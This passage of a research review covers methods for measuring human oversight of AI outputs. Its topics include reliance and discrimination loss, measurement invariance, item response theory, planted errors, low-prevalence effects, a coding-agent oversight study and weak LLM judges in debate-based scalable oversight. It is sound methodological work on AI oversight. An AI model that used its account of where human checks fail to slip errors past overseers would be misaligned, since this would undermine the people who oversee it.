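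Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build a full method on this idea. They treat the person's first answer and the AI's advice as two recommendations that the person must choose between when they differ. Their reliance level is the probability that the person then chooses the AI's recommendation, which is the switch fraction. They compare the person with a hypothetical rational decision-maker who knows how often each recommendation is right in each kind of case, but not which is right in the case at hand.

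Suppose the AI labels each answer as high or low confidence, and this is the only useful clue to whether it is right. Cara disagrees with it on 38 questions. On 24 the AI's confidence is high, and it is right on 20 of them. On the other 14 its confidence is low, and it is right on only four. With one point per correct answer, the framework uses four scores:

| Score | Whom to follow in the 38 disagreements | Correct out of 100 |
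|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline (R₀) | Always the AI, the better single source | 80 |
| Rational benchmark (R) | The AI when its confidence is high, otherwise Cara's first answer | 86 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark (Rₘ) | The AI in 18 of the high-confidence cases, otherwise Cara's first answer | 82 |
| Cara's performance (B) | The AI in 18 cases of her own choosing | 76 |

The mis-reliant benchmark is the best expected score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as Cara does. It lets Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall into two parts, each measured against the most that a rational person could gain from having both sources:

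Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀) = 4/6 = 0.67

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀) = 6/6 = 1.00

Cara loses four points because she follows the AI too rarely, in 47% of disagreements instead of 63%, and another six because she follows it in the wrong cases. Telling her to trust the AI more would address only the four-point loss.

The framework also resolves a contradiction in the usual definition of appropriate reliance. Cara and the AI together do worse than the AI alone, which suggests she relies on it too little. But she accepts 60% of its wrong answers and rejects only 15% of its correct ones, which by the usual definition suggests she relies on it too much. Guo and colleagues would say that she relies on the AI too little and is poor at choosing when to follow it.

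Measuring the loss in points also avoids overstating harmless deviations from the ideal reliance level. If the person and the AI were both guessing, any reliance level would do equally well, but a measure based only on distance from the ideal level could still show a large error.

Campagner and colleagues object that this approach accounts for whether people adopt correct advice but not whether they reject wrong advice. This criticism is fair for the reliance level alone, but following wrong advice lowers B, so the losses reflect it.

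A more serious problem is that discrimination loss does not measure skill alone. Someone who always follows the AI scores 80, and so would a rational person who had to follow it every time. The first person's discrimination loss is zero, so the framework attributes her whole shortfall to reliance. Ann, who accepted every answer without reading it, would have no discrimination loss. The measure shows how much a person loses by choosing the wrong cases, given how often she defers. It reveals little about the skill of people who almost always or almost never defer.

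### What participants need to know

A comparison with a rational decision-maker is fair only if the participants could have worked out what that decision-maker would do. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) makes this a condition for any claim that people decided badly. Participants need to know which answers they can give, which outcomes are possible and how the researcher will score their answers. They also need enough information, from the instructions or the case itself, to work out how likely each outcome is.

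Whether someone was right to take an umbrella depends on the forecast and on how much she minds getting wet compared with carrying it, not on whether it rains. If a researcher grades her decision without telling her how much each outcome is worth, she has to guess what the researcher counts as a good one.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. The framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Ten of the 39 (26%) gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only seven (18%) did so in every condition. For four others, the published description was too vague to tell. The sample doesn't include more recent experiments, which may be better.

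Payment was another weakness, as only seven of the 39 studies analysed decisions with the same scoring rule they had used to reward participants. At least 14 used a flat rule, under which the reward did not depend on how close a response was to the truth.

An overseer who lacks information can appear to lack skill. She has good reason to reject fewer answers from a more accurate AI. If researchers tell her that the AI is 90% accurate and then show her questions of which it gets only 70% right, a low hit rate may just mean that she believed them. Hullman and colleagues found such mismatches, in which participants learned the AI's accuracy on other data but saw it perform differently in the experiment.

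With a well-specified task, researchers can look for four sources of loss. A participant may start with the wrong expectations, fail to extract the information in front of her, combine the two badly, or choose the wrong action given what she believes. A course on spotting errors would mainly address the second of these, so it might do little for people whose main problem is misjudging how often the AI fails.

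The requirement gives researchers a standard against which to describe departures from rationality, so it doesn't assume that people are rational. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment that doesn't meet the requirement can still show that a treatment raised accuracy. The requirement only rules out claiming that people in one condition decided badly if they had no way to know what deciding well would involve.

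### What the benchmarks assume

The benchmarks depend on the payoffs that the researcher chooses. Suppose Cara is looking for tumours, and in all 38 disagreements the AI reports one and she does not. In the 14 low-confidence cases the AI is right four times, so following it causes ten false alarms but avoids four missed tumours. If a missed tumour is more than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm, a rational doctor would follow the AI in these cases too, and therefore in every disagreement. The benchmark would then equal the baseline, and reliance and discrimination loss would be undefined because both formulas would divide by zero. The same answers from Cara can therefore be assessed differently depending on how the researcher weighs the two harms, and there is often no agreed way to weigh them.

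The framework also needs the person's own answer from before she saw the advice. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary experiment in which participants judge 20 cases alone and then judge the same 20 with the AI. A concurrent design doesn't collect these initial answers. The framework also can't give full credit for repair, because its rational decision-maker chooses between two existing recommendations. If both are wrong, as on six of Cara's questions, the benchmark scores zero, but a good overseer might look at the two answers and find a correct third one.

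Estimating the benchmark is difficult when every case is different, as with essays or medical records, because a researcher cannot observe how often the AI is right about a text that appears only once. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two bounds. For the upper bound, they assume the rational decision-maker could learn the right choice in every case. For the lower bound, they group similar cases and test the resulting rule on data they held back. In a reanalysis of three published experiments, they relied mainly on the upper bound and used the lower one as a check.

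The upper bound tends to make people look worse. In Cara's case, it would raise the benchmark from 86 to 94, since the rational decision-maker would get all 38 disagreements right, and it would raise the mis-reliant benchmark from 82 to 88. The points she loses through poor discrimination would double from six to 12, although she could not have got all 38 right using the AI's confidence label, her only clue.

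## When scores from different conditions can be compared

An oversight experiment usually compares groups, such as people with and without an explanation, people using an old and a new AI model, or the same people before and after a course. A difference in their scores reflects a difference in skill only if the measure works the same way in each group. Psychometricians call this property measurement invariance. Gideon Mellenbergh and William Meredith gave it its usual definition in the 1980s and 1990s. A score X is an invariant measure of a skill θ across groups g if

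f(X | θ, g) = f(X | θ)

where f is the distribution of scores. Two people with the same skill then have the same chance of every possible score, whichever group they are in. The groups' average scores may still differ, but only because the groups differ in skill.

Random assignment does not guarantee invariance. Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, give the example of an experiment that measures the control group's outcomes in miles and the treatment group's in kilometres. The averages would differ even if the two groups were identical. Invariance also fails, more subtly, when the treatment changes how participants interpret the outcome questions.

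### Four levels of invariance

Researchers usually test invariance on questionnaires or test batteries with several parts. They model the score on each part as

X = τ + λθ + ε

The intercept τ is the expected score of a person whose skill is zero on the chosen scale, the loading λ is the number of points that one unit of skill adds, and ε is random error. Each level of invariance adds a requirement to the one before:

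| Level | What must be equal across groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which parts measure which construct | The structure of the test, but no quantities |
| Metric | Loadings (λ) as well | How strongly skill is related to other things, such as experience |
| Scalar | Intercepts (τ) as well | Average skill |
| Strict | Variance of the errors (ε) as well | Raw scores, including their spread |

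Suppose a code-review test follows X = 50 + 10θ without an explanation and X = 55 + 10θ with one, where θ is the reviewer's skill. The loadings are equal, which *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports* notes is enough for comparing correlations between constructs. But the intercepts differ, so scalar invariance fails, and two equally skilled groups would score five points apart if only one had explanations. If the test instead follows X = 50 + 6θ with an explanation, metric invariance fails too. A course that raises skill by half a unit would then add five points without explanations and three with them, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the course works less well alongside explanations.

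Joint accuracy on a yes-or-no task has the same form. In J = p(1 − FA) + (1 − p)H, the first term acts as the intercept and 1 − p as the loading on the hit rate. With false alarms at 10%, an AI that is right 75% of the time gives J = 0.675 + 0.25H, and one that is right 90% of the time gives J = 0.81 + 0.10H. Because the intercept and the loading both change with the AI's accuracy, joint accuracy fails metric and scalar invariance between AIs of different accuracy, even if people of a given skill still catch the same share of errors.

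A researcher who records only one score per person cannot test invariance, which is one reason Fu and Green recommend several measures of the same outcome. With a randomised treatment and three measures, their basic model has eight unknowns and can be checked against the ten variances and covariances in the data. The researcher can then fit a second model, in which the intercepts and loadings differ between the treatment and control groups, and see whether it describes the data better. For a course on oversight, the three measures could be hit rates on errors in code, contracts and arithmetic.

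### Questions scored right or wrong

Psychometricians analyze single questions with item response theory, which models the log-odds of a correct answer as a(θ − b), where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how strongly the question discriminates between levels of ability. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Wallin and Huang (2026) note in *Differential Item Functioning* that the groups may be experimental conditions as well as sexes or language groups.

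DIF is uniform if the log-odds of success on an item differ between conditions by the same amount at every level of ability. Highlighting the faulty line of a program might have this effect. DIF is non-uniform if the difference varies with ability, as when a technical explanation helps only the people who can follow it.

Trained overseers may catch an error more often than untrained ones simply because they are more skilled, so a difference in success rates is not enough to establish DIF. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure, a standard test, therefore compares people with the same total score. Suppose some overseers receive an explanation and others do not. Among those who caught six of ten other errors, 60 of 100 without an explanation and 75 of 100 with one caught the error being tested. The odds of catching it are 1.5 without an explanation and 3 with one, for an odds ratio of 0.5. The procedure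 pools these ratios across all total scores.

A test for differential item functioning (DIF) can be trusted only if people with equal total scores are equally skilled. If the explanation also made most of the other errors easier to spot, people with equal totals in different conditions will differ in skill. Judging how much DIF matters is also harder than detecting it. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) found that some common measures of its size classify the same questions inconsistently or systematically underestimate the effect.

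### Easier questions or better overseers

No statistical method can determine from the scores alone whether all the questions became easier or all the people became more able. Take three questions with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 and a discrimination of 1. A person of ability 0 succeeds on 73%, 50% and 27% of such questions. These rates rise to 82%, 62% and 38% whether each question becomes 0.5 logits easier or the person's ability rises by 0.5 logits. The results are the same because success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty.

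A question that is the same in both conditions, which psychometricians call an anchor item, shows whether scores rose because people improved or because the other questions became easier. If the anchor item's difficulty is 0 and its success rate stays at 50%, the other questions became easier, but if the rate rises to 62%, people improved.

A bad anchor gives a definite but wrong answer. In an example from Wallin and Huang, two groups answer five questions. The first three work identically for both groups, but the fourth and fifth are easier for the second group by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. A researcher who uses the fifth question as the anchor will overestimate the second group's ability by 0.8 logits and conclude that the first three questions are 0.8 logits harder for that group. Her model will fit the data exactly as well as the correct one, so comparing their fit won't reveal the error.

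When researchers don't know which questions are safe anchors, some methods choose the solution with the least total DIF. In the example, this means assuming that the median question did not change, which gives the right answer because three of the five did not. The assumption is risky in oversight research because an explanation or a better interface may help with every question. Researchers using such a method would then attribute the help common to all questions to people's ability, and would find DIF only where a question received more or less help than the typical one. Finding no DIF therefore doesn't show that assistance left the test unchanged.

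The same ambiguity affects Riedl and Weidmann's model, which compares a person's ability when they use a chatbot, κ, with a question's difficulty when they use one, β + γ. Adding 0.5 to everyone's κ and to every γ leaves all predictions unchanged, so whether AI makes people more able or questions easier is a matter of convention in this model.

Their finding that AI narrows differences in ability depends on a further assumption about the loadings. The data would look the same if people differed as much as before but each unit of ability raised scores only about 65% as much when an AI was available. The correlation between the two abilities doesn't depend on either assumption.

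Random assignment can replace an anchor when the treatment affects only the test. Riedl and Weidmann's participants worked with randomly assigned chatbots, so the two groups should have been about equally skilled. Those with the stronger model scored roughly six points higher, and it is reasonable to conclude that the chatbot made the difference. This reasoning does not work for a training course, which is meant to change the participants themselves. Both groups in a training experiment therefore need the same questions and AI answers. Even then, a course that teaches the very errors on the test may make those questions easier without improving oversight in general. Including types of error that the course did not cover helps researchers tell whether oversight improved more broadly.

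### When the AI is upgraded

Suppose that a hospital replaces its diagnostic AI with a better one and measures its doctors before and after:

| | Old AI | New AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Hit rate | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| d' | 1.28 | 0.76 |
| Joint accuracy | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Errors missed per 1,000 cases | 125 | 70 |
| Correct answers spoiled per 1,000 cases | 75 | 90 |

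Joint accuracy has risen by four points, although the doctors now catch a much smaller share of the AI's errors. If their hit rate had stayed at 0.50, joint accuracy would have reached 0.86. Before the upgrade, joint accuracy was five points higher than the AI's accuracy alone, and now it is six points lower. Patients are still better off than before the upgrade, because the new AI makes so few errors that fewer get past the doctors.

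A greater reluctance to reject can't fully explain the lower hit rate, since with an unchanged d' it would also have cut false alarms from 10% to about 3.5%. The doctors may have become worse at oversight, or the new AI's errors may be harder to spot, and d' would fall in either case. For example, suppose doctors catch 70% of blatant errors and 20% of subtle ones. If 60% of the old AI's errors were blatant but only 20% of the new one's are, the hit rate falls from 0.50 to 0.30 even though every doctor is as skilled as before.

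The hospital can find out by having doctors accustomed to each AI check answers from both. The two explanations predict different hit rates:

| Explanation | Doctors | Old AI's answers | New AI's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The errors became harder | Used to the old AI | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| | Used to the new AI | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| The doctors became worse | Used to the old AI | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | Used to the new AI | 0.30 | 0.30 |

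A simple before-and-after comparison covers only the old doctors with the old answers and the new doctors with the new answers. Both explanations predict 0.50 for the first pairing and 0.30 for the second.

Upgrading the AI can also change who appears to be the best overseer. In Riedl and Weidmann's reanalysis of the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the 1,621 participants differed almost as much in their readiness to defer (a standard deviation of 0.45 to 0.73 logits, depending on the task) as in their judgement (0.73 to 0.90). People who defer more readily score higher when the AI is right and lower when it is wrong, so a more accurate AI moves them up the ranking even if nobody's judgement changes.

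In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed data from a chess experiment in which 100 people chose moves in 30 positions. For one group, the quality of the AI's advice dropped from 80% to 20% after the twentieth position. The share of good final moves fell from 70% to 21% over the next five positions and recovered to 33% over the last five. Participants had also chosen a move before seeing the advice, and those first choices showed no comparable drop. Because the AI had no part in the first choices, they served as an anchor for comparing scores before and after the change. They suggest that the fall in good final moves came from the advice and how people used it, not from a loss of chess skill.

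### Making scores comparable

The most direct remedy is to freeze the AI's outputs, so that every group checks the same saved answers. Differences in hit rate then can't come from differences in the AI. Liu likewise recommends holding the AI's failures constant when comparing two interfaces. Frozen outputs make the experiment less realistic, however, because participants can't question the AI and its errors gradually become out of date. In their test of AI use, Peh and colleagues compromise by giving every candidate the same version of a live model with the same instructions, but letting candidates write their own prompts. Even identical prompts can produce different replies, so luck affects which errors a candidate meets. Peh and colleagues propose to measure this source of measurement error by running the same prompts repeatedly.

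With anchor items, only part of the test has to stay the same. A researcher could include the same 20 AI answers in both the old and the new test and let the rest change. But the anchors take up participants' time, and people who see them twice may remember them. The anchors must also work the same way in both conditions. If a new interface makes people read every answer more carefully, an old answer shown in that interface is no longer a valid anchor. Questions that people answer with the AI switched off avoid this problem, though they may measure something other than oversight.

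Researchers can also give everyone the same test without help at the end. Scores on this test can differ sharply from assisted scores. In a board game, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that players with an AI finished with an average of 27.3 of 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for those without. In later rounds without the AI, the players who had used it had no reliable advantage. Those who had done better with it tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31), so their assisted scores would have been a poor guide to who played best unaided.

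An unassisted test also has weaknesses. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had lost their AI helper solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, worse on both counts than people who had never had one. Some of the gap may reflect lost motivation instead of lost skill. More people had also dropped out of the control group, which may have exaggerated the difference. In oversight experiments, "unassisted" should mean checking AI answers without the explanation or tool under study, because a test with no AI answers would measure how well people solve problems alone.

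In a crossed design, each person works in both conditions, and researchers rotate the order of the conditions and the sets of questions. This removes differences between people from the comparison, but it takes longer, and what people learn in the first condition may carry over into the second. For example, someone who has just seen explanations may keep looking for the same clues when the explanations are gone. Rotating the order balances simple practice effects, but not a carry-over that occurs in only one of the two orders.

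If the conditions already differ in difficulty, people's first answers can be used to partly correct for this. Liu reanalysed a trip-planning experiment with 258 people in six conditions. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct final answers ranged from 21% to 72% and varied strongly with the complexity of the trips (p < 0.001). But people's first answers to the same questions varied similarly. Once Liu adjusted for them, the effect of complexity was no longer significant (p = 0.119). The difficulty of the trips therefore explained much of what looked like vulnerability to bad advice, although a smaller effect of complexity may remain.

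When some questions work differently between groups, researchers can use a partial invariance model, which lets the parameters of those questions vary between groups and holds the others equal. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) notes that this is enough to compare average levels of the construct, provided the remaining questions are sound anchors. In an oversight study, the comparison would exclude the questions that the assistance changed most, which may be the ones of greatest interest.

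Reporting the effect on each question preserves that information. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) did this for antidepressant trials. The standard deviation of the drugs' effects across symptoms was nearly as large as the average effect, and simulations showed that ignoring such variation can make standard errors up to 50% too small. A course on oversight could plausibly help people catch invented citations but not faulty arithmetic. Its average effect would then depend heavily on which errors the researcher chose.

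### Whether invariance is the right demand

One could object that assistance is supposed to change the task. If a tool highlights suspicious sentences, equally skilled people should catch more errors with it than without it. The tool is built to produce this difference, which by definition violates invariance.

The objection is right about claims about the person and the tool together. A hospital choosing between two interfaces can give comparable doctors the same cases and compare the outcomes, without asking whether the better interface improved the doctors or made the errors easier to spot. A researcher needs invariance to claim that one group is more skilled. Peh and colleagues draw on an older distinction between "effects with" a technology, which are changes in performance while people use it, and "effects of" a technology, which remain after it is gone. A higher hit rate with the highlighting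 tool is an "effect with" the tool. To claim an "effect of" the tool, the researcher would have to test people without the highlighting after they had used it.

The same question arose in school testing with calculators. Peh and colleagues describe a 1995 study by Bridgeman and colleagues, which found that the effect of calculators on a test of mathematical reasoning varied from question to question. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress sorts its mathematics questions by whether a calculator is needed, optional or of no use. Oversight researchers could similarly sort AI errors by whether a tool helps with them. Errors it doesn't help with would be candidates for anchors, and the rest would measure the tool's benefit.

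The political scientist Christian Welzel and colleagues, who study values across countries, make a more general criticism. They argue that statistical tests of invariance tend to reject measures on which groups truly differ a lot, because scores bunch together near the ends of the scale and their correlations weaken. They prefer to check whether the measure correlates with other things as theory predicts. Defenders of invariance testing reply that comparing those correlations already assumes that the scores are comparable. The criticism matters for oversight experiments, where hit rates near 0 or 1 are common. A failed test may mean only that one condition was too easy, so researchers should check whether scores bunch near the ends of the scale before concluding that they measure different things in the two groups.

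### Tests of invariance in AI research

Most invariance tests in research on people and AI concern attitudes. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed a 22-item trust questionnaire and tested it on 700 people in China and 726 in the United States. They accepted a level of invariance if adding its constraints worsened two standard measures of fit by no more than 0.010 and 0.015. The questionnaire passed every invariance test across gender. Configural and metric invariance also held across the two countries, but some intercepts and error variances differed. A Chinese and an American participant with equal trust could therefore answer some items differently, so simply comparing the countries' average scores could be misleading.

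Researchers also found partial invariance when they used one scale for different applications of AI. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) compared three domains, one of them decisions about loans. Full scalar invariance did not hold, but the model fitted acceptably once the intercept of one item could vary. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) is closer to oversight research because it compared experimental conditions, including one where only politicians decided on the EU budget. Its measures of legitimacy reached partial metric and scalar invariance only after the researchers let the loading and intercept of one item differ between conditions. Changing who made the decision apparently changed how that item worked.

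There appears to be no comparable test of hit rates, d' or other behavioural oversight scores. The closest work, by Riedl and Weidmann, is on answering questions with a chatbot, and it doesn't test whether a measure of error-catching works the same way in both conditions. Peh and colleagues note that their own test still lacks a differential item functioning (DIF) study. Whether behavioural scores can be compared between conditions therefore depends on the design of each experiment, and comparisons are safest where all groups checked the same AI answers.

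### Language models as stand-ins for human judges

Researchers sometimes replace the human overseer with a language model, which is cheaper and faster. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. In debate, two AIs argued for opposite answers, and a weaker model acted as judge. In consultancy, a single AI argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. Whether this also holds for people is a question of invariance between human and AI judges.

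A difference in overall ability between human and model judges would do limited harm. Suppose that model judges are right 60% of the time with consultancy and 70% with debate, and that people are one logit better at both. People would then score 80% and 86%, so debate would still be ahead, by a smaller margin. But if debates are also 0.5 logits harder for people to judge than for models of the same general ability, people would score 80% with consultancy and 79% with debate. This differential item functioning (DIF) between the two kinds of judge could reverse the conclusion.

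Kenton and colleagues suspect that such a difference exists, but in the opposite direction. Human judges might benefit more from debate than the models did, because developers train models mostly to answer questions directly, and judging a debate may be unusually unfamiliar to a model. The researchers also found that debate's advantage over letting the judge answer alone depended on the task and the strength of the judge. If the effect differs between models, there is little reason to assume that it will be the same for people. Kenton and colleagues call for studies with human judges.

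Studies that use language models to simulate human test-takers give further reason for caution. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), language models playing specific people rated computer skills on a scale calibrated with human answers. Their average was 2.4 logits above the human average, and they varied much less, with a standard deviation of 2.4 compared with 4.0 for humans. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes a case in which simulated examinees preserved the order of difficulty of the questions but misjudged the levels, with a typical error of 1.90 logits on a scale from −2 to 2. Models that judge debates are not imitating people, so these errors may not carry over exactly, but they suggest that a model's ranking of conditions is more trustworthy than its estimate of how far apart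 they are.

To check whether models can stand in for human judges, researchers can have people judge a random sample of the transcripts that the models judged, then compare the effect of debate, in logits, between the two kinds of judge. The sample needs to include every type of task, because people and models might respond alike to debates about reading comprehension but differently to debates about mathematics.

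## Planted errors, substitute tasks and self-reports

A researcher can fairly compare two groups that check the same saved answers, even if the task is nothing like oversight at work. A hospital that wants to use her results also needs to know whether people who catch errors in the experiment would catch them on the ward. How well the experiment can show this depends on where the errors came from, how often they appeared, what participants had to do and what the researcher recorded.

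### Planted errors

To count hits and misses, a researcher must know which AI outputs are wrong, and finding out takes a lot of work when the outputs are long. Many researchers therefore plant the errors themselves. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier examples, including a quiz in which a chatbot mixed invented answers with correct ones, and a maze task with wrong predictions from a simulated AI. Planting also supplies enough errors, since a researcher can plant 50 in a set of 100 answers, where a 90%-accurate AI would make only ten.

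A researcher who knows where each error is can check whether an overseer found it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) observe in *FindTheFlaws* that studies of scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI on tasks that are hard to check, have mostly recorded only whether the judge's verdict was right. A reviewer who rejects a proof because of its third line, which is sound, when the mistake is in the seventh is marked correct but may misjudge the next proof. Recchia and colleagues offer five datasets, on medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with expert notes on the errors in long solutions. For some of the datasets, they prompted models to insert flaws, which experts then reviewed and sometimes rewrote. They concentrate on errors serious enough to make the final conclusion wrong, so the datasets are less useful for testing whether an overseer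 notices lesser faults, which also matter.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, or more similar to one another, because researchers tend to plant flaws they can describe and be sure of. Errors that are too easy to spot may also change how participants treat the rest of the test. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought a model was less accurate when it failed on an easy task than on a hard one. One absurd planted error could therefore make participants suspicious of every later answer, which would raise both their hit rate and false-alarm rate.

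### How often errors occur

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In cancer screening and airport baggage checks, targets appear in well below 1% of cases.

When targets are rare, people mainly change their criterion, which is how much evidence they need before reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. The criterion rose by 1.80 standard deviations when targets were rare (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), while sensitivity did not change reliably (0.13, from −0.11 to 0.37). Smaller studies found larger criterion shifts, so publication bias may have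 inflated the average, but the direction was consistent.

An experiment with many planted errors could therefore give a fair estimate of d' but a badly inflated hit rate. If overseer B always set her criterion to maximise joint accuracy, she would catch 80% of errors when half the answers were wrong, but only about a third of errors when 10% were.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Overseers at work seldom get this feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shifted the other way and reported rare targets more readily. But people may not need feedback if they already know that targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy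 ones. The students received no feedback in the main part, but the researchers told them the proportions in advance. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them. Taking the majority verdict of seven students raised the miss rate, because on average each student was more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to catch it.

Planted items can also change how people judge the real ones. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images for prizes. Participants saw images with known answers, on which they received feedback, mixed with other images whose answers the platform wanted to learn. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the other images throughout. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the known images from 20% to 50%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images.

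Airports use a similar method, called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to train and monitor screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the principle with letters. In one experiment, 160 students looked for a T or an O, each present in 10% of the ordinary displays. The researchers added 50 displays that always contained a target. When all 50 contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter in the ordinary displays, but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that students looked first at items resembling the letter they had met most often, but did not inspect more items, which may explain this result.

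This benefits an airport that wants to catch more weapons, but it introduces error when a researcher is trying to measure oversight. If all the planted errors are invented citations, participants may become good at spotting those and remain poor at spotting faulty arithmetic. Their score would then overstate how many of the AI's natural errors they would catch.

Attention may also play a part. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Frequent planted errors might therefore keep overseers more alert than they would be at work. But all of this evidence comes from people looking at images, and the frequency of errors may affect people differently when they check an argument or a contract.

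### Programmers overseeing a coding agent

The October 2026 study *Looks Fine to Me* planted errors in a more realistic task. Its 36 participants each used an AI agent to write six short Python functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one had a silent defect that the automatic checks missed, and one had a blatant defect that they caught. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart rate and breathing.

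The study distinguishes three kinds of oversight, with these results for silent defects:

| Kind of oversight | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | Self-rated confidence and thoroughness, from 1 to 5 | Confidence of 4 or 5 in 34 of 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%) |
| Behavioural | Tests, code inspection, questions to the agent and similar actions | At least one check beyond the required one in 65 of 71 tasks (92%) |
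| Effective | Whether the participant fixed the defect | 28 of 71 tasks (39%) |

The 39% counts only defects that participants both spotted and fixed. Participants recognised four more defects but failed to fix them, so the hit rate for spotting alone was about 45%. The study defines effective oversight only for code with a planted defect, so it has no equivalent of the false-alarm rate.

The three measures agreed poorly. Confidence was almost as high after a missed defect as after a fixed one, and people did extra checks in more than twice as many tasks as they fixed the defect in. The choice of what to check mattered more than whether people checked at all. In 40 of the 71 tasks, they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those 40 they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of these 35, they saw the evidence but did not realise what it meant.

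Self-rated thoroughness was a somewhat better measure than confidence, at least for comparisons within the same person. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed (p = 0.014). But they gave the ratings after the task, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough. Participants who generally rated themselves highly did not spend more time or run more tests than others.

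Eye tracking added little. Across all participants, those who fixed a defect shifted their gaze less often (147 fixations a minute against 167), but the pattern reversed among the 16 who fixed one defect and missed one. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish fixed defects from missed ones. Time did distinguish them, at 10.8 minutes for fixed defects and 5.8 for missed ones, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

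The choice of planted error affected the results more than anything else the study measured. Nine of 12 participants fixed a billing function that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling function that merged back-to-back classes because it used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". A study with only the first error would have found a success rate of 75%, compared with 8% for a study with only the second. The researchers had not noticed this difference in their pilot.

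The agent was also wrong in four tasks out of six, a far higher rate than most programmers would tolerate. Participants saw their results after the first round, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They may have learned to check better, or realised that the experiment contained traps, as one said in an interview. Their vigilance did not seem to last. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a blatant one, but only one of 11 when a correct function came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, programmers whose agents are usually right would miss more silent defects than these participants did.

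### Substitute tasks

Some experiments replace oversight with a different task that is easier to score. Research on explanations, for example, often asked people to predict what the AI would decide. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) argued that this task forces people to study the AI and its explanations, which they may not do when making their own decisions.

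They tested this with photographs of meals and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time about whether the fat content exceeded a given level. One group of 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In a second experiment, 65 people made the judgement themselves with the AI's recommendation and an explanation. Everyone saw two kinds of explanation, one that showed similar meals and one that listed the ingredients the AI had recognised:

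| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust when predicting the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust when making the decision (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The substitute task was misleading about which explanation people would trust when they had to decide. In the real task, people trusted the list of ingredients more than the similar meals, although they were worse at catching errors with it. This difference in catching errors would not have shown up in joint accuracy, which was about 74% with similar meals and 73% with ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

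Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to think aloud while making the decisions. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. The researchers suspect that talking made participants think more analytically. Asking overseers to think aloud may therefore change the reasoning a study is meant to observe.

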